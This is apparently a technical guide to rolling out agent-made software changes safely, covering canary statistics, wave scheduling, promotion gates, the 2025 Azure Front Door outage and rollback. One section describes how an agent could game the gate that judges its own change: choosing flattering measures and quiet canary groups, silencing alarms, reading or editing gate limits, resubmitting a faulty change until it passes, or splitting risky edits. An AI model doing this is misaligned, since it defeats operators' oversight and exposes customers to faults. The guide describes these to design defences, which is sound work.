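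AWS recommends cells for services whose failure would do very serious harm, but says they do not suit every workload. Most small companies can get more protection for less money from credentials with narrow permissions and separate backups. Dividing customers among ten databases in one account would not have protected PocketOS, the car rental software company, because the token its agent found could have deleted all ten.

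A small company can get some of the benefit by starting with two cells. AWS suggests treating the existing system as the first cell, adding a router in front of it, and moving customers out gradually. If the company moved 5% of its customers to a second copy of the system in a separate account, an agent could make each change there first, using a credential that does not work on the cell serving the other 95%.

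## Choosing the canary's size, the order of waves and the waiting time

A canary reveals a fault only if it handles enough requests to trigger the fault and make it stand out from ordinary errors. A larger canary reaches that number sooner but exposes more customers. A longer wait delays every change behind it, which is a bigger problem when agents produce several times as many changes.

### How many requests a canary needs

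Suppose a fault makes a fraction p of requests fail at random. Each request then has a chance of 1 − p of succeeding, so the chance of seeing at least one failure in n requests is:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If a fault affects 1 in 1,000 requests, a canary that handles 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of showing it, and one that handles 3,000 has a 95% chance. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives about the number of requests needed for a 95% chance. The online shop's 5% canary receives 500 payment requests a minute, so it would need six minutes to reach 3,000.

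Waiting for 3,000 requests is enough only if errors are otherwise so rare that a single one attracts attention. Suppose 0.1% of a shop's payment requests normally fail and a new version raises this to 0.2%. In 3,000 requests, the old version would average three failures and the new one six, but either could easily produce four or five by chance.

To tell the two rates apart, the shop has to compare the canary with a control group, a set of machines still running the old version. A standard formula gives the number of requests each group needs:

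**requests per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)²**

Here a is the old error rate and b is the new one. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.002, the result is 7.84 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001, or about 23,500 requests in each group. The shop's canary would need 47 minutes to serve that many, and it would still miss the rise one time in five. If the shop used all its other machines as the control group, it would know the old error rate almost exactly and would need fewer requests from the canary, though still more than 10,000.

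The table compares the payment canary with one for a low-traffic refunds service, which handles 1,000 requests a day and sends a tenth of them to its canary.

| Fault | Requests needed | Payments (500 a minute) | Refunds (100 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors jump from 0.1% to 20% | About 30 | 4 seconds | 7 hours |
| 1 request in 1,000 fails, and none did before | 3,000 | 6 minutes | 30 days |
| Errors double from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 47 minutes | 8 months |
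| Errors rise from 0.1% to 0.15% | 78,000 | 2.6 hours | 2 years |

A canary can protect a service with little traffic from large faults, but not from small rises in errors. Even if the refunds service sent half its requests to the new version, it would need 47 days to confirm that the error rate had doubled. Its owner would do better to read every error or add traffic.

Google discusses two ways to add traffic. Artificial requests run much of the code but reproduce few of the conditions that build up in real use, and in a billing system they might charge real customers. "Teeing" copies each real request to the new version and discards its response. The copies can still distort the results if both versions share a cache, and the refunds service would have to prevent copied requests from paying out money.

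Subtle faults take many requests to detect, so Google suggests a small first stage that looks for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and then a larger stage for other measurements. At Meta, a service's owner can switch off a particular check on the smallest canaries, where it has too little data to support a conclusion (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026, *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*).

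Services that process long jobs need longer canaries, regardless of how much traffic they get. If the shop's nightly accounts take six hours to process, a one-hour canary ends before the new version has finished them.

### Who belongs in the canary

Both formulas treat requests as independent. That assumption fails when a fault depends on who sends the request or which machine handles it. If a new version breaks only for customers who pay in Danish kroner, a million payments in euros will not reveal the fault.

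A random canary can miss a rare configuration. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, 50 of which have an unusual network card. A random canary of 100 machines would include none of the 50 about 60% of the time, and a random canary of ten would miss them 95% of the time. The company can do better by listing its machine types, regions and kinds of customer and making sure the canary includes each of them. Ten machines are enough to cover five machine types and four regions, since every machine has both a type and a region. Ten can't cover all 20 combinations of type and region, so the rest have to wait for a larger wave.

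The canary also has to include whatever the change affects. If an agent edits the gift card code and the canary contains only customers who never use gift cards, the change will pass every check even if it breaks gift card payments.

Deliberately choosing a mix of machines for the canary makes it harder to compare with the rest. If half the canary machines are old and slow but few of the others are, the canary will look slow whatever the change does. Meta therefore compares the changed machines with a matched control group of unchanged ones. Each customer should also stay in one group. Google points out that a response from the canary can alter the customer's next request, which can affect the control group's results if it goes to a control machine.

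### Which groups go first

Most rollout plans start where a failure would do the least harm. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) includes a marking scheme for an agent that plans such rollouts for access policies. Of the 100 points, 35 are for moving from low-risk groups to high-impact ones, and 25 are for making each phase larger than the last. The agent loses 35 points if it puts a high-impact group, or one with unknown dependencies, in the first phase without a reason.

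It also loses 20 points for listing groups that don't exist. This mistake could be serious in practice. If an agent invented its first group, the first wave would be empty and produce no errors, so the rollout could advance without having been tested. A promotion gate should check that each wave contains the intended machines or customers.

Even where low-risk groups exist, such as test accounts and little-used services, they may never run the faulty code. An early success with them is therefore weaker evidence than a success with busy customers.

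A change to shared code can affect many services, so the rollout needs an order for updating them. Uber's *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* analyses 500,000 commits (saved code changes) and finds that 1.4% affected more than 100 services and 0.3% more than 1,000. Uber updates most of its services automatically, so one bad edit to a common library could break many at once. It now updates services in order from tier 5, the least critical, to tier 0, the most critical. A certain share of one tier must update successfully before the next tier can start, and too many failures stop the change.

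Uber's first settings were too slow. The company built a simulator from past deployments and each team's permitted deployment hours, and found that tier 1 services would wait at least 40 hours. A change that arrived after 22:00 UTC on Monday would not finish that week. While services waited, they could not automatically release their other updates. Uber used the simulator to find settings that would let every tier start within 24 hours, and later rollouts matched its predictions well. Other teams with good records of their past deployments could test their own waiting times this way before adopting them.

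### How far a fault gets in four waves

Suppose the company with 10,000 machines applies a change to 10 machines, then expands it at hourly intervals to a total of 100, then 1,000 and then all 10,000. If the company stops as soon as a fault appears, the damage depends on when that happens.

| When a machine fails | Machines with the change by then | Machines that have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes after receiving the change | 10 | 10 |
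| 90 minutes after receiving it | 100 | 10 |
| 150 minutes after receiving it | 1,000 | 10 |
| On a fixed date after the rollout ends | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the 90-minute case, the second wave has already started, but the 90 machines it added are still working. If the fault is a memory leak, a quick rollback would keep them from failing, because the leak stops when the old version returns. If the change has been corrupting files since it arrived, all 100 machines already have damaged files.

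A delay in noticing a fault has the same effect as a slower fault. If the company took 45 minutes to notice the 20-minute fault, the second wave would already have started and the change would have reached 100 machines.

Waiting a few more hours between waves would not help with a fault that appears on a fixed date. The company could instead run the new version in staging with the clock set forward. If the fault is an expiring security certificate, it could also give each wave a different expiry date, so that the first expiry affects only ten machines.

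Equal intervals are a poor use of the three hours. If the company waited two hours after the first wave and 30 minutes after each of the next two, the rollout would take just as long, but the 90-minute fault would appear when only ten machines had the change. However, this would leave less time to find faults that only a larger wave can reveal. If each machine handles ten requests a minute, the first ten machines handle 12,000 requests in two hours, which may be too few to detect a doubling of errors from 0.1% to 0.2%. The 100 machines in the second wave would handle the 23,500 needed in about 24 minutes, so a 30-minute wait is barely long enough.

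### Amazon's waves

Amazon also waits longest at the start of a rollout. Amazon engineer Clare Liguori described a typical pipeline in "Automating safe, hands-off deployments", a 2020 article that AWS (2021) included in its comments to the US standards agency NIST. AWS had 24 regions at the time.

| Wave | Regions in the example | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One with few requests | 12 hours |
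| 2 | One with many requests | 2 to 4 hours |
| 3 | Three | 2 to 4 hours |
| 4 | Up to 12 | 2 to 4 hours |
| 5 | The rest | 2 to 4 hours |

Starting in a quiet region limits the harm from the first attempt, and moving to a busy region next makes it likely that customers will use all the new code before the change goes further.

Each wave starts with a single machine or container, called "one box", which typically handles at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone. The change runs there for at least an hour. Most teams then update the other machines in batches of up to a third, one zone or cell at a time. Some teams use batches of only 5% but roll back a third of the machines at a time, so they can undo a bad change faster than they deployed it.

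These minimum waits add up to about a day, but a change usually takes four or five business days to reach every region. AWS adds waits for individual zones and cells. It also avoids deploying at night, on weekends and on office holidays, when an engineer would take longer to respond, and many teams also avoid Fridays and late afternoons.

On this schedule, a fault that took 90 minutes or even ten hours to appear would show up in the first region. A fault that took two weeks, like the one behind the Google Cloud outage, would have spread everywhere before it appeared.

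AWS can also require a minimum number of requests before a wait ends, and gives 100 requests to one function as an example. By the first formula, 100 requests give a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects 3% of requests, but only about a 10% chance of revealing one that affects 0.1%. A minimum that low mainly ensures that the canary has received some traffic before the wait ends.

### What more changes do to the waiting time

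A rollout of four or five days is hard to sustain when new changes arrive every few minutes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues discuss a four- to tenfold increase in code at Google and expect that ordinary waiting times and canary methods "will become bottlenecks".

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, and that agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

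Commits to GitHub have grown even faster. Willison (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer as saying it received 1 billion commits in all of 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by April 2026, about 14 times the 2025 weekly average. Deployments may have grown much less, because many commits never reach a production system.

Such growth would shorten each of the online shop's canaries if the shop follows Google's strong advice to run only one at a time. If the checkout service gets 20 changes a day, spread evenly around the clock, each can run in the 5% canary for 72 minutes and receive 36,000 requests. With four times as many changes, each would get 18 minutes and 9,000 requests, too few to detect a doubling of errors reliably.

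With ten times as many changes, each would get about seven minutes and 3,600 requests in the canary. The canary would still catch large faults, but it would probably miss the doubling. To collect 23,500 requests in seven minutes, the shop would have to expose about a third of its customers to every new change.

False alarms lengthen the queue because each one pauses or withdraws a good change. Meta spent a year improving its checks and reduced its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, according to KL and colleagues.

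More changes also make the canary more important, because people have less time to read each one. Dauginis and Chen write in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens, a delivery-kitchen company, had not yet seen code quality fall as AI wrote more of its code, which they attribute to careful human inspection. The company already puts more than 80% of its service releases through a canary.

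### Batches and overlapping waves

Testing several changes together can shorten the queue. If the shop had 80 changes a day, it could release them in four batches of 20. If 1% of changes are faulty, a batch of 20 has an 18% chance of containing at least one fault. When a batch does, the shop has to withdraw all 20 changes and find the faulty one. It can test half the batch, then half of whichever part contains the fault, and so on, which takes up to five more canary runs.

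With this method, the shop would average fewer than eight canary runs a day, compared with 80 if it tested each change alone. Batching is therefore efficient when faults are rare, but searching for the faulty change exposes some customers to the same fault again.

Halving a batch to find a fault works much less well when faults are common. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, found that about 5% of commits at Amazon's Prime Video led to incidents. At that rate, 64% of batches of 20 commits would contain at least one fault, and about a quarter would contain two or more. Halving also fails if two changes are harmless separately but cause a fault together, because they may land in different halves and neither half would then show the fault.

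AWS avoids large batches by overlapping its waves. As soon as one set of changes moves to the second step of a rollout, the next set starts the first step. Cloudflare does the same with Workers, where 50 releases in seven days works out to one every 3.4 hours on average. If each took 12 hours to spread, three or four would be under way at any time.

Overlapping changes can interact. Suppose change A has moved on to a second group of machines when change B enters the first. B then runs only on machines that already have A. If A proves faulty and the team withdraws it, the first group is left with B alone, a configuration nobody has tested. With four changes in progress, there are six pairs that could interact, and with ten there are 45.

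It can also be hard to tell which change caused a problem. AWS deals with this by rolling back all of a team's ongoing deployments in a region when a serious alarm goes off in any of that team's services. No one has to diagnose the fault first, but if ten changes are in progress, the rollback could undo nine good ones.

The shop could give each change a separate canary group so that their errors don't mix. The changes would still run together for the first time in a later, larger wave, so overlapping rollouts are safest for services that don't depend on each other. Cloudflare shows that a large operator can release at this pace, but it gives no figures on how often overlapping releases interfered with each other.

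### Letting risk and evidence set the pace

Papapanagiotou and colleagues want Google to invest in "Adaptive Progressive Rollouts", which would use sensitive automated checks to judge each change at machine speed. They give no results and few details. The most promising version would let safe changes through quickly and keep long waits for risky ones. Cloudflare already varies the pace in this way between customer groups.

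To do this for changes, a company has to predict which ones are risky. Kurup and colleagues trained a model on 2,980 Prime Video commits, 149 of which had caused incidents. They hoped to replace the freezes that stop all deployments during live sport. Judging by its results, the model would catch about 39 of the 50 risky changes in a batch of 1,000, miss the other 11 and wrongly flag about three safe ones.

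The changes the model cleared would still include the 11 it missed, or about one in 90. A low score can therefore justify a shorter wait but is a poor reason to skip the canary. The estimate may also be optimistic. The researchers had not tried the model on live deployments, and their test mixed older and newer commits, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was scoring.

Kurup and colleagues found that the complexity of the code predicted trouble much better than the number of lines changed, so it would be a mistake to fast-track every small edit from an agent. They also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge the commits directly. It caught about as many risky changes but, at the same scale, would have flagged roughly 200 safe ones, though newer models may do better.

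Meta uses risk scores much more widely. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the company's model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but the unflagged changes cause 40% of the incidents.

Meta lets some changes with low risk scores skip human review, and these caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Much of that difference is probably because Meta chose them for being low-risk. They still had to pass the health checks during deployment, which KL and colleagues describe as mandatory for every code and configuration change.

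*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes another large, unnamed company that has moved from holiday code freezes to a system that adjusts to risk. Smaller companies could start with *DRS-OSS* (2025), an open-source tool that scores the risk of each code change and can connect to GitHub.

These scores estimate how likely a change is to fail, but not how much damage a failure would do. Uber notes that edits affecting many services are no more likely than others to be faulty, but a fault in one of them does more damage. A regulated company in *Learning from Change* (2026) combines likelihood and damage in a score from 0 to 100, based on the change's complexity, past incidents, how much harm a failure could do and how easily the company could recover.

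*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends using such risk tiers to set the size and length of the canary. It is about agents that update themselves, but the same approach would suit changes to other systems. The shop might begin with these settings and adjust them as it learns how often each kind of change fails:

| Change | Canary | Before the next wave |
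|---|---|---|
| Low score, affects one service | 5% of traffic | 3,000 requests and at least 30 minutes |
| Medium score, or an agent with no record yet | 5% of traffic | 23,500 requests and at least 2 hours |
| High score, or code that many services share | 1%, then 5% | 23,500 requests at the 5% stage and at least a day, including the evening peak |

The request counts tie the rollout's pace to how quickly evidence comes in. At noon the canary might handle 23,500 requests in well under an hour, while at night it could take until morning. The minimum times are for faults such as slow memory leaks, which may not appear any sooner with more traffic. The shop should also set these limits before the rollout starts. If it used an ordinary statistical test and kept checking until the result looked good, the error rates in the formula would no longer hold.

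An agent should not choose its own tier. It might also get around the tiers accidentally, by splitting one risky change into 20 small edits that each score low. The shop could catch this by scoring all of an agent's recent edits to the same service together.

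## Deciding whether a change goes further

A promotion gate compares machines that have a change with machines that don't. It can approve a faulty change if it measures the wrong thing or measures too early. On October 29, 2025, a faulty configuration passed every health check during its rollout on Microsoft's Azure Front Door, and servers began crashing about two minutes after most sites had received it.

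### Why comparing with yesterday misleads

Suppose 0.1% of the online shop's payments failed yesterday. Today the shop starts a canary with a harmless change, but a problem at a bank causes 0.3% of payments to fail on every machine. A gate that compared the canary with yesterday would wrongly withdraw the change.

The opposite mistake does more harm. If 0.05% of payments normally fail at night and a bad change doubles that to 0.1%, the canary's failure rate matches yesterday's average and the change goes further. Comparing the canary with a control group at the same moment avoids both mistakes, because the bank's trouble and the time of day affect both groups.

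Machines that have run for weeks can differ from ones that have just restarted, for example because they already hold frequently used data in memory. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips therefore recommend comparing the canary with a "baseline", a freshly started copy of the old version. But a small baseline handles far fewer requests than the rest of the fleet, so the shop would know the old version's error rate less precisely.

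Comparing the canary with a control group doesn't reveal a fault that harms both equally. If the new checkout version overloaded a database that all 1,000 machines share, payments would fail everywhere and the canary would look no worse than the rest. So the shop also needs an absolute limit, such as stopping the rollout if 1% of all payments fail.

### Choosing the measures and limits

Google advises using a few measures that stay steady when a service is healthy and change sharply when it isn't. Davidovič and Beyer (2018) found in *Canary Analysis Service* that such measures were surprisingly rare, since much of what a service reports is useful only for debugging. Adding weaker measures increases false alarms. A harmless change that must pass 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

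Percentages can mislead when the numbers are small. A rise from one failure to two is a doubling but may be due to chance, so a limit should also require a minimum number of failures. AWS's *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment*, which covers releasing new versions of agents, suggests setting limits at current performance and tightening them as performance improves. The same approach would suit changes that agents make to other systems.

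For its checkout service, the shop might write down these limits before a change reaches the canary's 50 machines:

| Measure | Promote | Hold | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed payments | No rise compared with the control group | Still unclear after two hours | A clear rise, or 1% of all payments fail |
| Purchases per 100 visitors | Less than 2% below the control group | 2% to 5% below | More than 5% below |
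| Machines sending reports | All 50 | One or two silent | Three or more silent |

The third row is there because a crashed machine may send no errors, as in the CrowdStrike outage. Gates don't always treat missing data as a failure. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, Kayenta labels missing data separately and fails the measure if the owner has marked the data as required.

A company can also create basic checks automatically. Dauginis and Chen explain that CloudKitchens generates alerts for each service from the figures it already reports, including memory use, restarts, and the speed and availability of calls. The same basic checks then apply to every change, whoever wrote it.

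### Checking more than once

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the team runs it once, at a time fixed beforehand. If the team checks at five evenly spaced times and acts on the first bad result, a harmless change has about a 14% chance of failing the test. With ten checks the chance is 19%, and with 100 it is 37%. A team that releases 20 harmless changes a day would get about four false alarms a day with ten checks per change, instead of one with a single check.

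Waiting until the end to check the results would leave customers exposed to an obvious fault. A sequential test sets limits that let the shop check as often as it likes while keeping the overall false-alarm rate low.

One such test, the sequential probability ratio test, can work from failed payments alone. The shop's canary receives 5% of traffic, so a harmless change should account for about 5% of all failures. If the change doubles the failure rate, the canary's share rises to 9.5%. The gate keeps a running score and updates it after each failure:

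**failure in the canary: add ln(0.095 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.64**

**failure elsewhere: add ln(0.905 ÷ 0.95) ≈ −0.049**

The gate withdraws the change if the score reaches ln(0.8 ÷ 0.05), or 2.77, and passes it if the score falls to ln(0.2 ÷ 0.95), or −1.56. These limits give about a 5% chance of withdrawing a harmless change and an 80% chance of catching a doubling. With the score rescaled and rounded to whole numbers, a canary failure adds 13 points, a failure elsewhere subtracts one, and the limits are 57 and −32.

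With the usual ten failures a minute across the shop, this test would take about ten minutes on average, compared with about 17 for a single check with the same error rates. If a fifth of the canary's payments failed, five failures would arrive in three seconds and the gate would withdraw the change. A bank problem that raised failures everywhere would not bias the score. The change would still have to complete its minimum bake time before promotion.

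If a customer retries a failing payment ten times, the shop should count one failure, because ten related failures are weaker evidence than ten separate ones.

### Canary Analysis Service, Kayenta and Gandalf

The best-documented automatic gates date from 2018 to 2020. Google's Canary Analysis Service evaluated changes but didn't make them. A separate rollout tool set up the canary and specified which machines to compare. The service then ran checks, such as whether the canary crashed more often than the control group, and returned a pass or a fail. It needed at least five minutes of data and failed the change if any check failed. It had default checks for common kinds of software, so teams could use it without choosing any measures.

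In 2018 the service evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. Davidovič and Beyer give no accuracy rate, but they estimate that it had probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they report that teams that did not use it had noticeably more such outages. This comparison is weak evidence, since careful teams may have been more likely to adopt the service.

Google and Netflix released Kayenta as open-source software in April 2018 (SiliconANGLE, 2018). Its default method removes extreme values from each measure and applies the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. Kayenta then combines the measures into a score from 0 to 100, using weights the owner has chosen. A high score promotes the change, a middling score can require a person's approval, and a low score triggers a rollback.

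Netflix expected Kayenta to make thousands of judgements a day by the end of 2018, but Kaul and Phillips do not say how often those judgements were correct. According to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimated that canary releases could prevent a quarter of its incidents. That estimate does not measure Kayenta's accuracy.

A new version of one service can break another that calls it, so Microsoft added a system called Gandalf above the local health checks to detect faults across Azure, beyond the machines that had the change, and link them to recent rollouts. In *Gandalf*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall for control-plane rollouts. At those rates, the system would catch 998 of 1,000 bad rollouts and wrongly flag about 54 good ones. The recall figure can include only bad rollouts that Microsoft eventually recognised.

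The documentation for Argo Rollouts, a current deployment tool, still describes these methods. Its *Kayenta* page gives an example that runs a canary and a fresh baseline side by side for an hour and has Kayenta compare them. Meta's newer deployment checks can't be ranked against Microsoft's Gandalf because the two companies measured different things.

### Azure Front Door, October 29, 2025

Azure Front Door carries website traffic through more than 200 edge sites, which are groups of servers close to users. When a customer changes its settings, the control plane translates them into data for the servers. A protection system then releases the data in stages, continuing only if the servers remain healthy. In October 2025 it waited about a minute between stages, so that customers' changes could take effect worldwide in five to ten minutes.

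Pingoru's *Global issue with Azure FrontDoor CDN* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's final review of the outage. When two versions of the control plane handled a series of valid customer changes, they produced data that the servers could not process safely. Microsoft's tests missed the problem because they did not cover every feature across versions.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | The control plane produces the faulty data |
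| 15:36 | The data reaches a pre-production stage, where the servers appear healthy |
| 15:39 | Most edge sites have the data |
| 15:41 | Servers begin to crash, starting in pre-production |
| 15:43 | The protection system blocks all further configuration changes |
| 15:45 | Crashes have spread to every edge site |

In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain that the health checks passed because each server reported success to the rollout system once it began using the new data, before it cleared the old data from memory. A bug in that clean-up caused the crash. Each stage also rechecked the health of the earlier ones, but this did not help because most sites had received the data before the first server crashed.

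The false success also made recovery harder. Once the rollout had reached most sites, the protection system saved the faulty configuration as the "last known good" copy, which it would use for an automatic rollback. Microsoft had to remove the faulty settings from that copy by hand and reload it at every site. The outage slowed or interrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites (InfoQ (2025)), and service returned to normal at 00:05, more than eight hours after the first crash.

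Afterwards, Microsoft fixed both bugs and made servers finish all processing before they report success. It added a stage before the canary and lengthened the waits, which raised the worldwide rollout time to about 45 minutes. It also added a "Food Taster" to each server, a separate process that handles no customer traffic and loads every new configuration first. If that process crashes, the server keeps running with its old configuration.

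The changes appear to work against this kind of fault. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 drill in which a deliberately faulty configuration crashed the Food Taster, and the system stopped the update in about five seconds without affecting customers. By then Microsoft had begun shortening the waits again, and by March 2026 changes spread in about 20 minutes. The shorter wait is reasonable for faults that appear when a configuration loads. The canary and its waiting time still matter, because the Food Taster receives no customer requests and would miss a fault that depends on them.

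A similar mistake happened elsewhere in Azure on September 30, 2026. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an update to gateways that connect customers' networks to the cloud. After restarting, some gateways passed their health checks before they had recovered their settings and routes, so the update moved on to their backups. Some customers then had no working gateway until the machines fell back on saved settings. Microsoft expects to finish improving these health checks by March 2027.

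A gate should therefore test the last step that users depend on. The shop should wait for completed payments, for example, because a checkout program can start normally and still be unable to take money.

### Why the agent that made a change should not run the gate

Suppose the agent that cut the shop's payment timeout to 200 milliseconds assumed that slow payment responses were rare. If it also ran the gate, it might choose page speed as the main measure, which the change would improve. It might pick a quiet group of customers for the canary, silence the payment alarm as noise, and approve the change. It could do all this without intending to deceive anyone, because each decision follows from the same mistaken assumption.

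Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a Google rule for software development, called Independent Harnesses, which requires the agent that writes code to be strictly isolated from the agent that defines its tests or reviews the result. The separation is meant to keep the first agent's biases out of the tests. The rule covers code and tests, but the same reasoning applies to the canary.

An agent may also try to find out what criteria the gate applies to its change, as some agents did with the grading in the InfraBench trials. An agent that can read the gate's settings could tailor its change to them, and one that can edit the settings could raise a limit.

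An agent can also get a faulty change past a gate by resubmitting it. If the gate catches a certain fault 80% of the time and the agent submits the same change five times, the fault has a 67% chance of passing at least once. Google's service had a further weakness because it learned what was normal for each program from past rollouts. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if a user kept retrying a dangerous change, the service would eventually accept the fault as normal. An agent told to get a change released could retry far more persistently than a person. The shop should therefore reject a second attempt at an identical change unless a person has found that the first failure was a false alarm.

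People also override gates. In an earlier Azure Front Door outage, on October 9, 2025, the protection system had correctly blocked some faulty data, but engineers bypassed it during a manual clean-up. The data spread and affected availability for about 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft now requires clean-up work to go through the same stages and checks as other changes. Agents with permission to do maintenance need the same restriction.

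At the shop, the coordinator could choose the canary, the checkout team could set the measures, and only the engineer on call could silence an alarm. An ordinary program would apply the limits. The agent could still ask to stop its own rollout, because an unnecessary stop usually does much less harm than an unnecessary promotion.

### Freezing a change during its canary

A canary's results apply only to the version that ran in it. If an agent notices a few errors and edits the change halfway through the canary, the gate decision will be based on mixed results from two versions, and the second may have been tested for only a few minutes.

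*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (November 2026) sets out rules for deciding whether a change goes further when agents update their own prompts, memory and tools. The agent's proposal becomes a frozen candidate, and the organisation fixes the measures and required results before testing the candidate on fresh data. The candidate cannot change during its canary, and any edit creates a new candidate that has to start again.

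The plan must also state what will stop the canary and who has the authority to stop it. For repeated checks, the paper recommends either a sequential test or a fixed operating limit. The record should include a hash of the candidate (a short code calculated from its contents) so that anyone can confirm that the version released is the version tested.

The paper distinguishes a failed test from an inconclusive one. Both leave the old version in place, but an inconclusive result may justify collecting more data if the plan allowed for it. This distinction would help the shop's refunds service, whose canary gets so few requests that many harmless changes would produce inconclusive results. If every inconclusive result counted as a pass, the service would have almost no protection.

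### Language models as judges

Some faults do not appear in any measure. Suppose a new version of the checkout puts the wrong delivery date in confirmation emails. Payments succeed, pages load quickly and nothing crashes, so every check in the shop's table passes. A language model could compare a sample of emails from the canary and the control group and detect that the dates no longer match the orders.

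Models can also find such faults in what customers write. Google's Detectr collects posts from social media, support requests and product forums, discards irrelevant ones, groups the rest by problem, and writes a report for the responsible team. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Detectr has been the main alert for many outages and has reduced their effect on customers by hundreds of hours in total. To use complaints in a promotion gate, the shop would also have to record which version each customer had. Complaints arrive late and anyone can invent one, so they are better grounds for holding a change than for withdrawing it automatically.

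A language model is a weaker safeguard when it judges changes that the same model wrote. Suppose an independent judge would catch 90 of 100 faulty changes. If a same-model judge shares the author's mistaken assumption in 60 of them and approves those, it can catch only about 36 of the other 40, so about 64 get through instead of 10. Using another company's model as the judge would reduce this problem but not remove it. Withholding the author's explanation would also help, since a persuasive explanation can lead the judge to make the same mistake.

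A judge can also be too generous. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* simulated 3,000 series of ten updates, about half of them harmful. Each harmful update lowered the agent's true score by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gate required an improvement of at least 0.05. When the judge overrated every update by 0.25, harmful updates looked like improvements of 0.15, and the gate accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 series. When the gate first used a trusted method to measure the judge's bias and then corrected for it, it accepted no harmful updates.

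The correction worked only when the sample used to measure the bias resembled the updates under test. In another simulation, the bias was 0.25 but was estimated from the sample as 0.05, and the gate accepted harmful updates in every series. The paper did not test a real agent, so the simulations show how a biased judge can let harmful updates through a gate but not how often this happens in practice.

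Google combines model judges with fixed rules when it evaluates the agents that respond to its incidents. A model grades the agent's reasoning, while ordinary code checks whether the proposed repair exactly matches the correct one, including details such as the program and version. Human experts verify the reference answers. Similarly, the shop could let a model hold a change that passes the numerical checks, but never approve one that fails them. A rise in failed payments is evidence against the new timeout even if the author and the judge both rated 200 milliseconds as long enough.

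## Undoing changes, and handling those that cannot be undone

Withdrawing a faulty change limits the damage only if the withdrawal works. The online shop can restore an old payment timeout in seconds, but it can't unsend an email. An operator should therefore work out how to undo a change before an agent makes it.

### Four classes of change

| Class | Examples | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the old version undoes it | A timeout; new page code that leaves stored data alone | A canary and automatic rollback |
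| Undoing it takes extra work | Double charges; orders saved in a wrong format | A record of every effect, a tested repair procedure, and a cap on how many records one run can change |
| Undoing it is possible only for a limited time | A deleted volume that the host keeps for 48 hours; lost records that a backup still holds | An alert that reaches someone well before the time runs out |
| Nothing undoes it | Leaked customer data; sent messages; a destroyed sole copy | A person's approval beforehand, or no access for the agent |

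One change can belong in two rows. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have saved the full earlier state, whoever acted must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. The shop's timeout change stops meeting the last condition as soon as a customer's payment fails. Restoring the setting prevents more failures, but the shop has to deal with the lost purchases separately.

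A command's name is a poor guide to whether its effects can be undone, since the same command can delete a scratch volume or the only copy of a database. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call, and labelled 115 of the 203 that change anything as irreversible. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a class that is harder to undo. Much of the disagreement was about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Operators can use such labels as a first draft, but should test the undo procedure for each action that matters.

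### Automatic rollback and the last configuration that worked

An automatic rollback begins when the promotion gate withdraws a change. The release tool cancels the next wave, restores the old version on the machines that have the new one, and checks whether the failing measure recovers. If it doesn't, the tool should alert a person, because the change may have damaged something that the old version can't repair, such as stored data.

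The rollback must also prevent the change from returning. Under GitOps, the deployment program may reapply the faulty timeout unless someone corrects the code repository too. An agent still trying to speed up the checkout page could make the same edit again. The shop should block further edits to that setting until someone has investigated the failure.

Returning to the previous version is not always safe, since that version may be only an hour old. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends returning to a version that the team has designated as good, rehearsing the rollback every quarter, and aiming to finish it in under five minutes. This advice is about an agent's own prompts and permissions, but it applies equally to the systems an agent changes.

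A rollback has to reach the machine, and some CrowdStrike machines crashed before they could download a corrected file. Cloudflare's servers now "fail stale" where possible, keeping their last working configuration when they can't use a new one. If no old copy is available, the service either "fails open" and carries on with reduced functions, or "fails closed" and stops. Bot scoring fails open, because Cloudflare would rather deliver traffic without scores than not deliver it. The shop would want its check on who may issue refunds to fail closed.

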